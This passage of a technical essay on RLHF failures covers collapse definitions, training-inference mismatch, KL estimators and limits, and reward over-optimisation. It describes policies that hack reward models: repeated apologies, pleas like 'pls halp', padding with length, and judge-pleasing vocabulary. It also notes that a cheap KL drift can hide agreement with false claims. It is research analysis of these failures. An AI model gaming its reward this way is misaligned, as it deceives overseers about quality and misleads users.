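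Later experience with RLHF supports at least the KL penalty. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a paper on training reasoning models in several stages, recommends adding a KL penalty when an RLHF run collapses early. It also recommends averaging the loss within each response before averaging over the batch, which limits how much longer responses grow.

Under the definition used here, pattern collapse is over-optimisation rather than a breakdown, because PPO was still raising the reward. The failures with the entropy bonus, which Zheng and colleagues call "training collapse", are better candidates for a breakdown.

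### One word for several failures

Other papers use "collapse" in still more senses. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a drop in reward on tasks with checkable answers. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) applies it to single questions, in experiments that reward a model when its answers to the same question agree.

| Work | What "collapse" refers to | What happens to the reward |
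|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Responses follow patterns that score well but that people don't prefer | Rises |
| Song and colleagues | An abrupt, severe drop in the average reward on training responses | Falls |
| *What Broke & Why* | Entropy drops towards zero and responses become identical | Its spread shrinks to zero |
| *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* | One answer letter has more than 30 per cent of the probability | Can rise, since agreement earns it |
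| Liu and colleagues, on response length | Responses shrink to formatting markers | Points for format remain |

Two teams could each report that a fifth of their runs collapsed and be describing entirely different kinds of failure. The 30 per cent rule would even count a question as collapsed when the model is rightly confident of the answer. Lost variety may also be an acceptable trade-off, unlike a reward that has dropped to zero.

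### When two programs disagree about one model

Some breakdowns come from rounding differences between two programs. Teams usually generate responses with one program, such as vLLM, and compute the updates with another, such as FSDP. Both use the same weights, but they add numbers in different orders, and at limited precision the order affects the result. The two programs therefore give the same token slightly different probabilities, so the update uses different probabilities from those used to generate the text.

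Most of the differences are tiny, but a few are not. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B's solution to a competition problem. After "The problem states", the generating program wrote "that". The training program, with identical weights, gave the highest probability, about 56 per cent, to a colon and a line break. In the paper's training runs, the largest gaps in log-probability were close to 1. A gap of 1 means that one program's probability for a token is about 2.7 times the other's.

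To test whether such gaps can break a run by themselves, the researchers built VeXact, a text generator whose probabilities match the training program's bit for bit, and trained the same models with it and with vLLM. They first used REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm that makes one update per batch and doesn't clip, so that neither old data nor clipping could affect the comparison.

With vLLM, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model improved until about step 280. Its training reward then fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its reward on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the same model kept improving, reaching a training reward of 0.753 and an AIME 2024 reward of 0.534.

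The researchers then used GRPO to train a smaller Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters. With VeXact, the reward stayed around 0.93. With vLLM, the result depended on which program supplied the old probabilities in the ratio. When the training program recomputed them, the reward sank from 0.87 to about 0.40 over 650 steps, then partly recovered. It began to drop again around step 1,610 and was near zero by about step 1,665. When the code used vLLM's own probabilities, the reward fell to roughly 0.4 but never to zero.

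In the recomputed run, the KL divergence between the updated policy and the policy that generated the batch stayed almost flat for the first 700 steps, while the reward was already falling. This divergence is different from drift from the reference policy. The gradient spike came even later.

The experiment is persuasive because it isolates the mismatch and because the GRPO result held across three seeds and in a small Llama model. But the main experiments were all on mathematics, and none used a reward model trained on human comparisons.

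### Does a lower learning rate cure the problem or delay it?

In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the mismatch grows during a run, which would not be expected if it were only rounding noise. They trained Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on about 13,000 mathematics problems. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the smaller model's validation accuracy collapsed around step 300 as the mismatch rose sharply. At 10⁻⁷, the mismatch stayed small. The researchers hypothesise that large, noisy updates move the weights into regions where rounding errors have bigger effects.

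They also tried the standard remedies. Importance sampling reweights the data to correct for the difference between the two programs' probabilities. Most versions delayed the collapse, but it was then more complete than without the correction. Only one version, which caps the weight of each token, prevented it. FP16, a number format that stores finer fractions than bfloat16, didn't prevent the collapse. The May experiment had more success with combined corrections. Capping the token weights and discarding responses with a large total mismatch came close to VeXact's results.

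Zhang and colleagues found a useful warning sign in the length of the responses. It jumped from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000, around step 110 in the smaller model and step 90 in the larger one. They prove, under mild assumptions, that the mismatch shifts the gradient by at most

C · T²

where T is the response length and C depends on the mismatch per token. Tripling the length therefore raises the limit on the error ninefold.

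Their remedy is to halve the learning rate at regular intervals until it reaches a tenth of its starting value. For the smaller model, intervals of 125 and 204 steps kept training stable, but an interval of 250 only postponed the collapse. For the larger model, an interval of 160 steps worked best. They recommend setting the interval at 1.8 times the step at which length jumps, a rule based on only these two models.

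The same formula gives some reason to think that mismatch matters less in ordinary RLHF, where answers are often much shorter. The limit is about 200 times lower for a 250-token answer, roughly the length of the Stack Exchange answers in *A Long Way to Go*, than for a 3,500-token answer. This is only suggestive, because the formula gives a limit rather than an estimate.

A fix that slows training down may only delay a collapse. Song and colleagues studied a related fault, in which the generating program uses an outdated copy of the weights that is refreshed every S updates. In Llama models of 1 and 3 billion parameters, the highest stable learning rate was roughly inversely proportional to S. Above that rate, the time to collapse was roughly inversely proportional to the learning rate. Halving the rate might therefore make a run stable or only double the time before it collapses, and the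 reward curve would look healthy for a long while either way.

If the same rule held for the runs of Zhang and colleagues, a run that collapsed at step 300 would last until about step 3,000 at a tenth of the learning rate. The rule may not carry over, because the fault is different and Zhang and colleagues note that their slower run did not simply repeat the faster one at a tenth of the speed. But a team that stopped such a run at step 1,000 couldn't tell whether the lower learning rate had prevented the collapse or only delayed it. Song and colleagues call a run stable if it doesn't collapse within its training horizon, so their label also depends on when training stops.

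### Where to draw the line

A spike that fully recovers is hard to call a failure, since it wastes only computing time. *Ring-lite* (2025) describes "reward collapse" as a steep fall from which the reward never returns to its baseline. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), which trains models with automated judges of safety, uses "deep collapses" for sharp dips during training. In one of its runs, the safety score fell to 0.530 and ended below its starting value, so the run made the model less safe overall.

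Recovery can also be temporary. In the recomputed GRPO run, the reward partly recovered before it went to zero, and an observer at step 1,000 might have concluded that the run was recovering for good. A sensible test for breakdown is whether the reward stays well below its earlier level for the rest of the run, so nobody can apply it until the run has ended.

"Well below" still has to be defined by a number, and that number is a choice. *Zero Collapse* (2026), a study of tasks whose rewards change abruptly, counts a run as collapsed if its reward once reached 5 but averages less than 1 over the last 100 epochs. If that final average is 5 or more, the run counts as "sustained high", even if its reward fell from 100 to 5. The paper states that "sustained high" doesn't mean near-optimal, but a reader who saw only the totals could easily miss that.

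Thresholds chosen after a failure deserve extra caution. *LEGO-RL* proposes an alarm when agreement between the generating and training programs drops below 0.95. In the run it analyses, agreement fell below that level at step 21, four steps after learning had ceased and eight steps before someone stopped the run. That one run can't show how often healthy runs would set off the same alarm. Response length has a similar weakness as a warning sign, since Zheng and colleagues saw it change early in training under every method they tried.

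Sometimes a breakdown disappears when the team repeats the run. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), a small Gemma 4 model's accuracy fell to zero, and its loss and gradient spiked. The researchers ran it again with the same seeds, and it trained normally. One likely reason is that some GPU operations don't always add numbers in the same order, one of the sources of variation VeXact had to eliminate. The paper reports both attempts but takes its results from the second. If other teams rerun their failures without mentioning them, published tables will make training look more reliable than it is.

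Even a perfect test for breakdown would miss many bad runs and reject some useful ones. In Zheng and colleagues' plain PPO run, the win rate fell while the loss was stable and the reward was rising, so the test would have found no breakdown. A run that does break down may already have produced a good checkpoint, and Zheng and colleagues expect the best results to come before the collapse.

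## Does a large KL divergence from the reference policy mean that a run has failed?

An engineer can apply a KL limit at any step of a run, unlike a test for lasting breakdown. If the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy exceeds, say, 10 nats, the engineer stops the run and calls it a failure. Whether that label is fair depends on how large a change 10 nats represents and how much the policy improved as a result of that change.

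### Nats per response and nats per token

For a given prompt x, the sequence-level KL divergence is the average, over responses y sampled from the policy, of

log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the log-ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference policy is a sum with one term per token. If the policy makes each token of a 200-token response about 5 per cent more likely than the reference policy does, each term is about 0.05 nats and the sum is about 10 nats. The per-token KL is that sum divided by the number of tokens, so 10 nats is 0.05 per token over 200 tokens but 0.01 per token over 1,000.

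Published limits on KL divergence are hard to compare when it is unclear whether they are per response or per token. Roitman's textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 3 to 10 as a healthy range, while *What Broke & Why* puts the maximum at about 0.5. If both figures are per response, the 0.5 limit is much stricter, but if only the 0.5 is per token, a 200-token response could diverge by 100 nats, ten times the top of Roitman's range.

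Response length also changes during a run, and longer responses can have a higher sequence-level KL even if the KL per token stays the same. In the Stack Exchange answers, length grew from 203 to 257 tokens. At a constant 0.05 nats per token, that growth would raise the sequence-level KL from about 10 nats to 13.

### Why the estimate can be negative

Computing the exact sequence-level KL would require summing over every possible response, so training programs estimate it from sampled responses. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compares the usual estimates, k1, k2 and k3. For example, suppose the reference policy writes token A or B with equal probability, and the policy now writes A 60 per cent of the time. The true KL is 0.0201 nats.

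| Estimate | Formula for one token | If the policy writes A | If it writes B | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | log(π / π_ref) | 0.182 | −0.223 | 0.0201 |
| k2 | half the square of k1 | 0.017 | 0.025 | 0.0199 |
| k3 | π_ref / π − 1 + k1 | 0.016 | 0.027 | 0.0201 |

With k1, four in ten single-token estimates are negative, because the policy sometimes samples a token to which it gives a lower probability than the reference policy does. The negative values cancel out over many tokens, but early in a run, when the true KL is close to zero, a whole batch can average below zero by chance. InstructGPT used k1, and DeepSeekMath, the paper that introduced GRPO, used k3, which is never negative. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found that k2 and k3 had smaller errors than k1 in small samples. In large samples k2 did worse, because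 it is slightly biased.

The true KL can't be negative, so a k1 estimate that stays negative is no longer measuring it. One possible cause is that the responses didn't come from the current policy. For instance, if they had all come from the reference policy, the expected log-ratio would be zero or less, no matter how far the current policy had moved.

*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports on reinforcement learning with diffusion language models, which refine many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. In the run whose penalty used the k1 estimator of KL, the policy improved at first and then collapsed. Its KL estimate fell sharply below zero while the gradient norm grew out of control, so an alarm set for high KL would never have gone off.

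The choice of estimate also affects training, because the code uses it to compute the penalty. The code can subtract the estimate from the reward, as InstructGPT's did, or add it to the loss, as GRPO does. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compares the four combinations of estimate and placement on Qwen and Llama models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, with β from 0.05 to 1. The task was mathematics with checkable answers, so these runs were not strictly RLHF.

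| Estimate | Subtracted from the reward | Added to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | Stable | Unstable at several values of β |
| k3 | Partial or complete collapse at every β | Stable |

Training with k1 in the loss was probably unstable because the gradient of k1 is zero when averaged over the policy's own samples, so the penalty adds noise to the updates without restraining the policy. Two teams could therefore report the same β and the same estimate when only one of them had a working penalty. Of the two stable versions, k1 in the reward gave better models than k3 in the loss. For Qwen at β = 0.05, its scores were on average 6 per cent higher on mathematics and 19 per cent higher on college physics, chemistry and biology.

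### A small β makes a large drift optimal

Ziegler and colleagues' formula for the ideal policy explains why a well-behaved run can end far from where it started. It takes only a few lines to derive. For each prompt, define

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy, a form that Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, also use:

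r(x, y) = β · log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x)

Now put this expression for r into the RLHF objective. The terms in π_ref cancel, and what remains is

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL( π ‖ π* )

Z(x) does not depend on the policy. The last KL is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best possible policy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes π* as the reference policy tilted towards high-reward responses, with β determining how steep the tilt is.

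To see how much drift that implies, suppose the reward model's scores for the reference policy's responses follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The tilt then moves the average score up by 1/β, and the KL of the ideal policy is

1 / (2β²)

If the reference policy's reward scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the ideal policy's KL divergence from it is 2 nats at β = 0.5, 50 at β = 0.1, and 1,250 at InstructGPT's β = 0.02. The last figure doesn't predict the divergence in an actual run, because real scores don't follow a bell curve that far out and OpenAI stopped its runs after about 500 iterations. But for any set of scores, lowering β never brings the ideal policy closer to the reference policy.

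A team that sets β to 0.1 and calls a KL divergence of 10 nats a failure may therefore have contradicted itself. If the bell-curve assumption is roughly right, any run that optimises well for long enough will exceed 10 nats, so only the runs that learned least will stay under the limit.

### Best-of-n as a yardstick

A KL divergence in nats is easier to interpret when compared with that of a familiar method, such as best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score. This method involves no training, but keeping only the highest-scoring response changes the distribution of responses, so it also produces a KL divergence from the reference policy.

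Let u be the share of the reference policy's responses that score below a given response. For a single random response, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n has density n · uⁿ⁻¹, so its log-ratio is log n + (n − 1) · log u. Under that density log u averages −1/n, which gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Keeping the best of 16 responses gives a KL divergence of ln 16 − 15/16, or about 1.84 nats. A drift of 10 nats corresponds to much stronger selection, keeping the best of about 60,000 responses.

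The calculation assumes that no two samples tie. When the reference policy often repeats itself, the true divergence is smaller, so the formula gives an upper bound. For example, if the highest-scoring response already has a probability of one half, a policy that always gives that response has a divergence of only 0.69 nats, and the divergence for best-of-16 can't be larger than that.

KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved from the reference policy, but it doesn't measure the policy's quality. A PPO run can drift in ways unrelated to the reward, and how quality changes as KL grows is an empirical question about over-optimisation.

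### The price of a habit

Suppose the reference policy produces some event, such as a particular opening phrase, with probability p, and training makes that event certain. The change with the smallest KL keeps all the reference policy's responses in which the event occurs, in their original proportions, and drops the others. Each remaining response becomes 1/p times as likely, so every log-ratio, and therefore the KL, is −ln p.

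A harmless change in behavior can produce a larger KL divergence than a harmful one. If the reference policy opens one in a hundred responses with "Happy to help with that", a policy that always does so adds 4.6 nats to the KL divergence. If the reference policy agrees with users' false statements one time in ten, a policy that always agrees adds only 2.3 nats on prompts where this can occur. A limit of 3 nats would therefore rule out the harmless change but allow the harmful one.

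KL divergence depends only on how unusual the new behaviour was before training, not on whether it is harmful. Training can therefore strengthen bad habits that the reference policy already has without increasing KL much. In the 2019 run with the flipped signs, the model wrote fluent, explicit text while its KL penalty was still working.

In practice the harmful habit would look even smaller in the logs, because teams usually average KL over all prompts. If one prompt in twenty contains a false claim, 2.3 nats becomes 0.12. Partial changes are cheaper still. Raising the probability of an event from q to a costs at least

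a · ln(a / q) + (1 − a) · ln( (1 − a) / (1 − q) )

A dangerous kind of response can go from one in a thousand to one in a hundred with a KL divergence of 0.014 nats. Nobody would notice this tenfold increase on a KL plot.

### KL as an alarm

The KL curve is still useful to the person running the training. Logging it adds almost no overhead and requires no new human labels. *What Broke & Why*, which draws on runs with checkable answers, lists KL spikes among the warnings that came 30 to 100 steps before the reward broke. Roitman also gives more weight to the curve's shape than to its height, treating a slow rise as normal and a sudden spike as something to investigate.

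Çağatan and Akgün used RLHF to train Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. The reward model was based on human preferences, and a GPT-4o-mini judge compared the models' summaries with reference summaries. In well-tuned runs with a KL penalty, KL rose quickly at first and then slowly. They also tried replacing the penalty with a bonus for unpredictable text, which requires no reference policy. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, where the penalised runs worked well, all the bonus runs soon over-optimised.

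The difference makes sense, because a KL penalty grows as the policy moves away from the reference policy and pulls it back, whereas the bonus grows when the policy makes its own responses less likely. In the runs with the bonus, the KL between one version of the policy and the next kept increasing, even when the run looked healthy early on. Engineers may get an earlier warning from this step-to-step KL than from the distance to the reference policy. But it isn't reliable either, since it stayed almost flat in the GRPO run with mismatched programs while the reward was already falling.

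Some teams control the KL directly. Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β during training to keep the KL near a target. A simple controller might raise β by 2 per cent after each batch whose KL is above the target and lower it by 2 per cent after each batch whose KL is below it.

A controller that adjusts β during training to hold the KL near a target limits drift without anyone having to guess the right β in advance. If it works, however, the KL stays near the target in good and bad runs alike, so the engineer has to watch β instead. If β keeps climbing, the policy is gaining more and more reward by moving away from the reference policy, which may be real progress or exploitation of a flaw in the reward model.

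### Reward errors that cost almost no KL

The usual argument for limiting KL is that the reward model is trustworthy near the text it was trained on, so a policy that stays close can't go badly wrong. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this argument can fail completely. The paper writes the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of a response and X is the reward model's error. Whether the argument holds depends on how quickly large errors become rare. As t grows, the probability of an error above t shrinks at least exponentially if the error distribution is light-tailed, and more slowly than any exponential if it is heavy-tailed.

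The proof uses a policy that makes a few enormous errors slightly more common. The numbers below illustrate this with a heavy-tailed distribution, where an error above t has probability 1/t³, and a light-tailed one, where it has probability e⁻ᵗ. The policy produces errors above t in a small share of its responses and otherwise behaves like the reference policy.

| Errors above | Share of responses | Gain in average reward | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
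|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | At least 10 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | At least 10 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy needs less and less KL for the same gain as the errors grow larger and rarer. Kwa and colleagues prove that, for any heavy-tailed reward, some policy has arbitrarily high average reward and a KL arbitrarily close to zero. If the true value V is light-tailed, such a policy is no more useful than the reference policy. They also prove that if error and true value are both light-tailed and independent, and true value has no upper limit, lowering β towards zero makes the true value of the ideal policy grow without limit, while its KL also grows. In theory, then, a run can be worthless at a KL near zero or excellent at a very large one.

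How much this matters in practice depends on how heavy-tailed the scores of real reward models are. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, on tens of thousands of token sequences. The scores looked light-tailed, apart from an ambiguous result when the larger model scored random tokens. They also searched for sequences that the larger model badly overrated. The best one they found was so improbable that using it in 1 per cent of responses would have increased the KL divergence by 13.35 nats and the average reward by about 0.02.

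There is another reason to doubt that ordinary training would find the catastrophic policies that the theorem proves exist. PPO can only reinforce responses that the policy samples, and in the first row of the table, the reference policy makes an error above 1,000 once in a billion responses. InstructGPT's whole run sampled only 256,000 responses. The researchers expect that both the reward and the KL would grow in most runs, and they note that a bounded reward rules the problem out.

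The assumption that the reward model's errors are independent of quality is the weaker part of this reassuring result. OpenAI researchers had already found that optimising against a reward model can lower true quality, which shouldn't happen if the errors were light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the responses a reward model overrates tend to be bad in other ways. They are also wary of holding KL at a fixed target, because if the errors are heavy-tailed, the policy can still raise its reward by making its exploits more severe, and doing so may lower the quality of its other responses.

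Çağatan and Akgün's runs with the bonus give a more ordinary reason to distrust a universal KL limit. In the 1-billion and 6.9-billion models, KL grew steadily without an immediate collapse. In the 2.8-billion model, similar KL values came with severe over-optimisation, and the policy never beat its SFT model. Oddly, the middle size did worst, and the researchers ran each setting with only one seed, so some of this may be chance. But a limit based on the 1-billion model would have been too loose for the 2.8-billion model.

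### Runs without a penalty

A KL limit assumes that staying near the reference policy is desirable, but many recent recipes for reasoning models don't rely on that assumption. Liu and colleagues cite several studies which suggest that a KL penalty may hold back improvement. One method they describe, GPG, drops both the penalty and the clipping. Their own method, CPGD, also has no penalty for distance from the reference policy and limits only how far each update moves the policy from its previous version. The model trained with CPGD scored 11 per cent better than its starting model across a set of visual reasoning tests.

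Shah and colleagues found more mixed results. With fresh data, smaller values of β gave higher scores. When the data came from versions of the policy that were 5 to 20 updates old, training was unstable without a penalty, and either of the two working penalties stabilised it. A penalty can therefore help keep training stable, even when the policy's final distance from the reference doesn't matter.

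All these experiments use rewards that a program can check. A correct answer remains correct however unusual the text around it is, so the policy has less to gain from strange text than it would with a learned reward model. The success of these recipes is therefore little evidence of whether RLHF can work without a penalty, but it does show that a large KL divergence isn't a fault in itself. A team that has dropped the penalty may not keep a reference policy in memory, in which case it has no KL to report.

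### When the reference policy moves

Other teams keep the penalty but periodically replace the reference policy with the latest version of the policy. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains why this can work better than a fixed reference. It defines coverage as the average number of responses one has to sample before getting an optimal one. The paper constructs a problem in which the starting model needs at most six attempts, but REINFORCE, the algorithm on which PPO and GRPO build, still takes exponentially long to solve it. The expected reward rises at every step, but for a long stretch the policy makes the optimal response rarer, until it hardly ever samples it and has almost nothing to learn from.

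A KL penalty with a fixed reference doesn't prevent the policy from losing the optimal response. To let the policy get close to the best possible reward, the penalty has to be weak, and a weak penalty takes effect only after the optimal response has almost vanished. Losing that response adds little KL divergence. If it has a probability of one sixth under the reference policy, never giving it means making an event with a probability of five sixths certain, which by the −ln p rule adds only 0.18 nats. KL divergence is large when a policy adopts behavior that was rare under the reference policy, but it can be very small when the policy gives up something good.

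With resets, the penalty can be strong, because the policy needs to improve only a little before the reference is updated to match it. Huang and colleagues prove that several simplified algorithms related to PPO and GRPO then reach a near-optimal policy, and that the amount of training required depends on the starting model's coverage. The proofs cover policies much simpler than a full language model, and the problem on which REINFORCE fails was designed to produce that failure, so they don't show how often real runs get stuck this way.

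A KL limit is also unreliable when the reference policy is reset during training. In the earlier example with a bell curve of scores, the ideal policy for β = 1 is half a nat from its reference. If a team trains to that policy, makes it the new reference, and does this for ten rounds, the final policy is the one that a single run with β = 0.1 would reach, because each round applies the same tilt again. The final policy is 50 nats from the SFT model, but the logged KL never goes above 0.5. A team with a limit of 10 nats would stop the single run and approve the ten rounds, although both lead to the same policy.

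A project with several rounds of training, such as *Safe RLHF*, has the same problem even without resets during a run, because the later rounds' KL values don't measure the total distance from the SFT model. Finding that distance requires keeping the SFT model and measuring against it separately.

### When a KL limit is a good stopping rule

A KL limit is most useful when the team bases it on its own earlier runs. Suppose that in five earlier runs, human judges stopped preferring the policy's newer checkpoints between 12 and 18 nats. Stopping the sixth run at 12 nats is then a sensible way to save computing time and labelling costs, provided that the starting model, reward model, prompts, typical response length, KL estimate and reference policy are the same. If the team moves to a larger model or retrains the reward model, it has to find the limit again.

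A sudden jump in KL deserves attention whatever the limit is. If KL goes from 4 nats to 9 within a few steps after hundreds of steps of slow growth, it makes sense to pause the run, save the weights and read some responses, even though 9 nats would have been unremarkable after a gradual rise.

Using the same limit to define failure is much harder to defend. A checkpoint at 14 nats that wins 64 per cent of comparisons with the SFT model and has kept its other abilities is usable by any reasonable standard. It has exceeded the team's limit, most likely because the limit was too low. A checkpoint at 2 nats that agrees with every false claim shouldn't go to users, even though it is well within the limit.

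## When does a rising reward count as a failure?

A rising proxy reward can accompany success or failure, even though every RLHF run aims to raise it. In Zheng and colleagues' plain PPO run, the reward kept rising while the win rate fell. Judging whether a run succeeded therefore requires some other measurement of the responses.

### Over-optimisation, reward hacking and overfitting

Quality measurements can reveal over-optimisation, but to show reward hacking a researcher has to find the error that the policy exploits. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a simple case in which the reward model accidentally learned to give high scores to responses that contained apologies. The policy exploited this by apologising repeatedly, and the run eventually collapsed.

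A policy can exploit an error in the reward and still get better overall. In *A Long Way to Go*, about half of the Stack Exchange policy's reward gain came from longer answers, yet simulated judges preferred the policy to the SFT model. Quality can also stay the same while the score rises. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) reports an example from prompt rewriting rather than RLHF. The new prompt used vocabulary that an AI judge favoured, which raised the pass rate on one criterion from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

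Overfitting is different from over-optimisation. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but worse on new examples of the same task, judged by the same measure. In over-optimisation, as Lambert explains in *Over Optimization*, the policy does get better at scoring well on the reward model, but that score is an imperfect measure. One way to tell the two apart is to have the same reward model score responses to new prompts. If that score has stopped rising, the policy is probably overfitting its training prompts. If it is still rising but people see no improvement, the policy is over-optimised.

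The distinction is less clear when the reward model has itself overfitted its comparisons. Researchers at Anthropic tested for this in 2022 by splitting their preference data in half, training one reward model on each half, and optimising a policy against only one of them. Lambert reports that after about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model no longer carried over to the other. This test can detect errors peculiar to one half of the data. If labellers in both halves liked long answers too much, both reward models would share the error and the test would not detect it.

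Researchers don't use the terms "reward hacking" and "reward overoptimization" consistently. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) treats them as synonyms. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton treat overoptimization as a special case of reward hacking, and overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

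### Human preference against KL

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used human judges to measure over-optimisation. Their policies summarised Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. The team trained a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model on labellers' choices, then used PPO to train policies against it with different KL coefficients. Labellers compared each policy's summaries with those written by the original posters.

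Policies trained against this reward model with KL penalty coefficients of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 reached KL divergences of 3.8, 9.4 and 19 nats, respectively. The most heavily optimised policy reached about 250. Light optimisation produced summaries that people liked better than before, but as optimisation increased, their preference fell further below what the reward model predicted. Eventually, people liked the policies with higher predicted scores less.

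This curve shows that too much optimisation did harm, but it can't show at which step a particular run went wrong, because each point is a different policy rather than a checkpoint of one run. The human judgements behind it are fairly trustworthy, because labellers agreed with the researchers 77 per cent of the time, compared with 38 to 46 per cent in OpenAI's 2019 project.

A divergence of 250 nats is very large for such short texts. Over 48 tokens, it averages more than 5 nats per token, so a typical token was about 180 times as likely under the policy as under the SFT model. This policy, which kept writing "postponees", still gave the rough gist of each post, but it ended most summaries with a plea such as "pls halp".

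Another of the team's tests suggests where the pleas came from. The researchers took summaries from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories without asking for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. A 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the version with the added question higher about two times in three, while a 6.7-billion-parameter one did so only about one time in four. The smaller model may have been a later version than the one the policy was trained against, so the link to the pleas isn't certain. The test is still much better evidence of reward hacking than the curve alone, because it identifies an error that the policy could have exploited.

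Stiennon and colleagues write that optimisation "eventually overfits", although their measurements show over-optimisation in the sense used here. They found the same effect with ROUGE, which isn't a learned reward. When they drew up to 2,048 summaries of a post and kept the one with the highest ROUGE score, quality peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, than when they used a reward model to choose.

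The project still succeeded. The final 1.3-billion-parameter policy had a KL divergence of 18 nats, and the 6.7-billion-parameter policy had a divergence of 14. People preferred the smaller policy's summaries to the human-written ones 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a supervised model ten times its size.

Even so, the reward model seems to have been less reliable on the successful policy's output. It agreed with labellers on 69.7 per cent of pairs of outputs from the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model, but on 62.3 per cent of pairs from the RLHF policy. Labellers also agreed less with one another on the RLHF policy's pairs, so some of the drop may have occurred because the outputs in each pair were harder to tell apart.

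### A large reward model in place of people

Measuring a whole curve precisely takes many human judgements. Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, which they called the gold reward model, and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and scored the policy's responses with the gold model.

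Gold scores first rose and then fell. The researchers described the curves with d = √KL, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and R, the gain in gold score over that policy:

- Best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Roughly, α measures how quickly quality improves at first, and β measures how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it later. This β is a constant fitted to the data, not the coefficient of the KL penalty, which was zero in nearly all of these reinforcement-learning runs.

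The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 responses, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 responses, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, which is a known flaw, but the alternatives the researchers tried either predicted later results less well or needed an extra constant.

Larger proxy models had smaller values of β, so the policy could move further from its starting point before quality fell. Training the proxies on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 they were hardly better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL.

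Adding a KL penalty didn't change the gold score at any given KL, so it only made the policy stop earlier on the same curve. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend heavily on their settings. The result is consistent with the steadier training that Zheng and colleagues got from a KL penalty, because a run can be steadier without reaching a higher gold score at the same KL.

The fall in gold scores casts doubt on Kwa and colleagues' reassuring case, in which errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Such errors can make a gain look bigger than it is. If error and quality follow bell curves with the same variance, a response whose proxy score is 2 points above average is, on average, only 1 point better. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data,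 the proxy may keep rewarding length even when the extra words don't help.

### Past the peak but ahead of the start

Take the reinforcement-learning formula with α = 1 and β = 0.5. The slope of the curve is

α − β − β log d

and quality peaks where this is zero, at log d = α/β − 1 = 1. That gives d = 2.7, or a KL of 7.4 nats. Quality is back at its starting level when log d = α/β = 2, which gives d = 7.4, or a KL of 55 nats.

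| KL (nats) | d | Gain in quality over the start | Past the peak? | Better than the start? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.31 | No | Yes |
| 7.4 | 2.7 | 1.36 | At the peak | Yes |
| 16 | 4.0 | 1.23 | Yes | Yes |
| 25 | 5.0 | 0.98 | Yes | Yes |
| 55 | 7.4 | 0.00 | Yes | Level |
| 100 | 10.0 | −1.51 | Yes | No |

Between 7.4 and 55 nats, the policy is getting worse but is still better than the SFT model it started from. This range counts as a failure if each checkpoint is compared with the best one, but not if it is compared with the SFT model, so two people can disagree about it while using the same accurate measurements.

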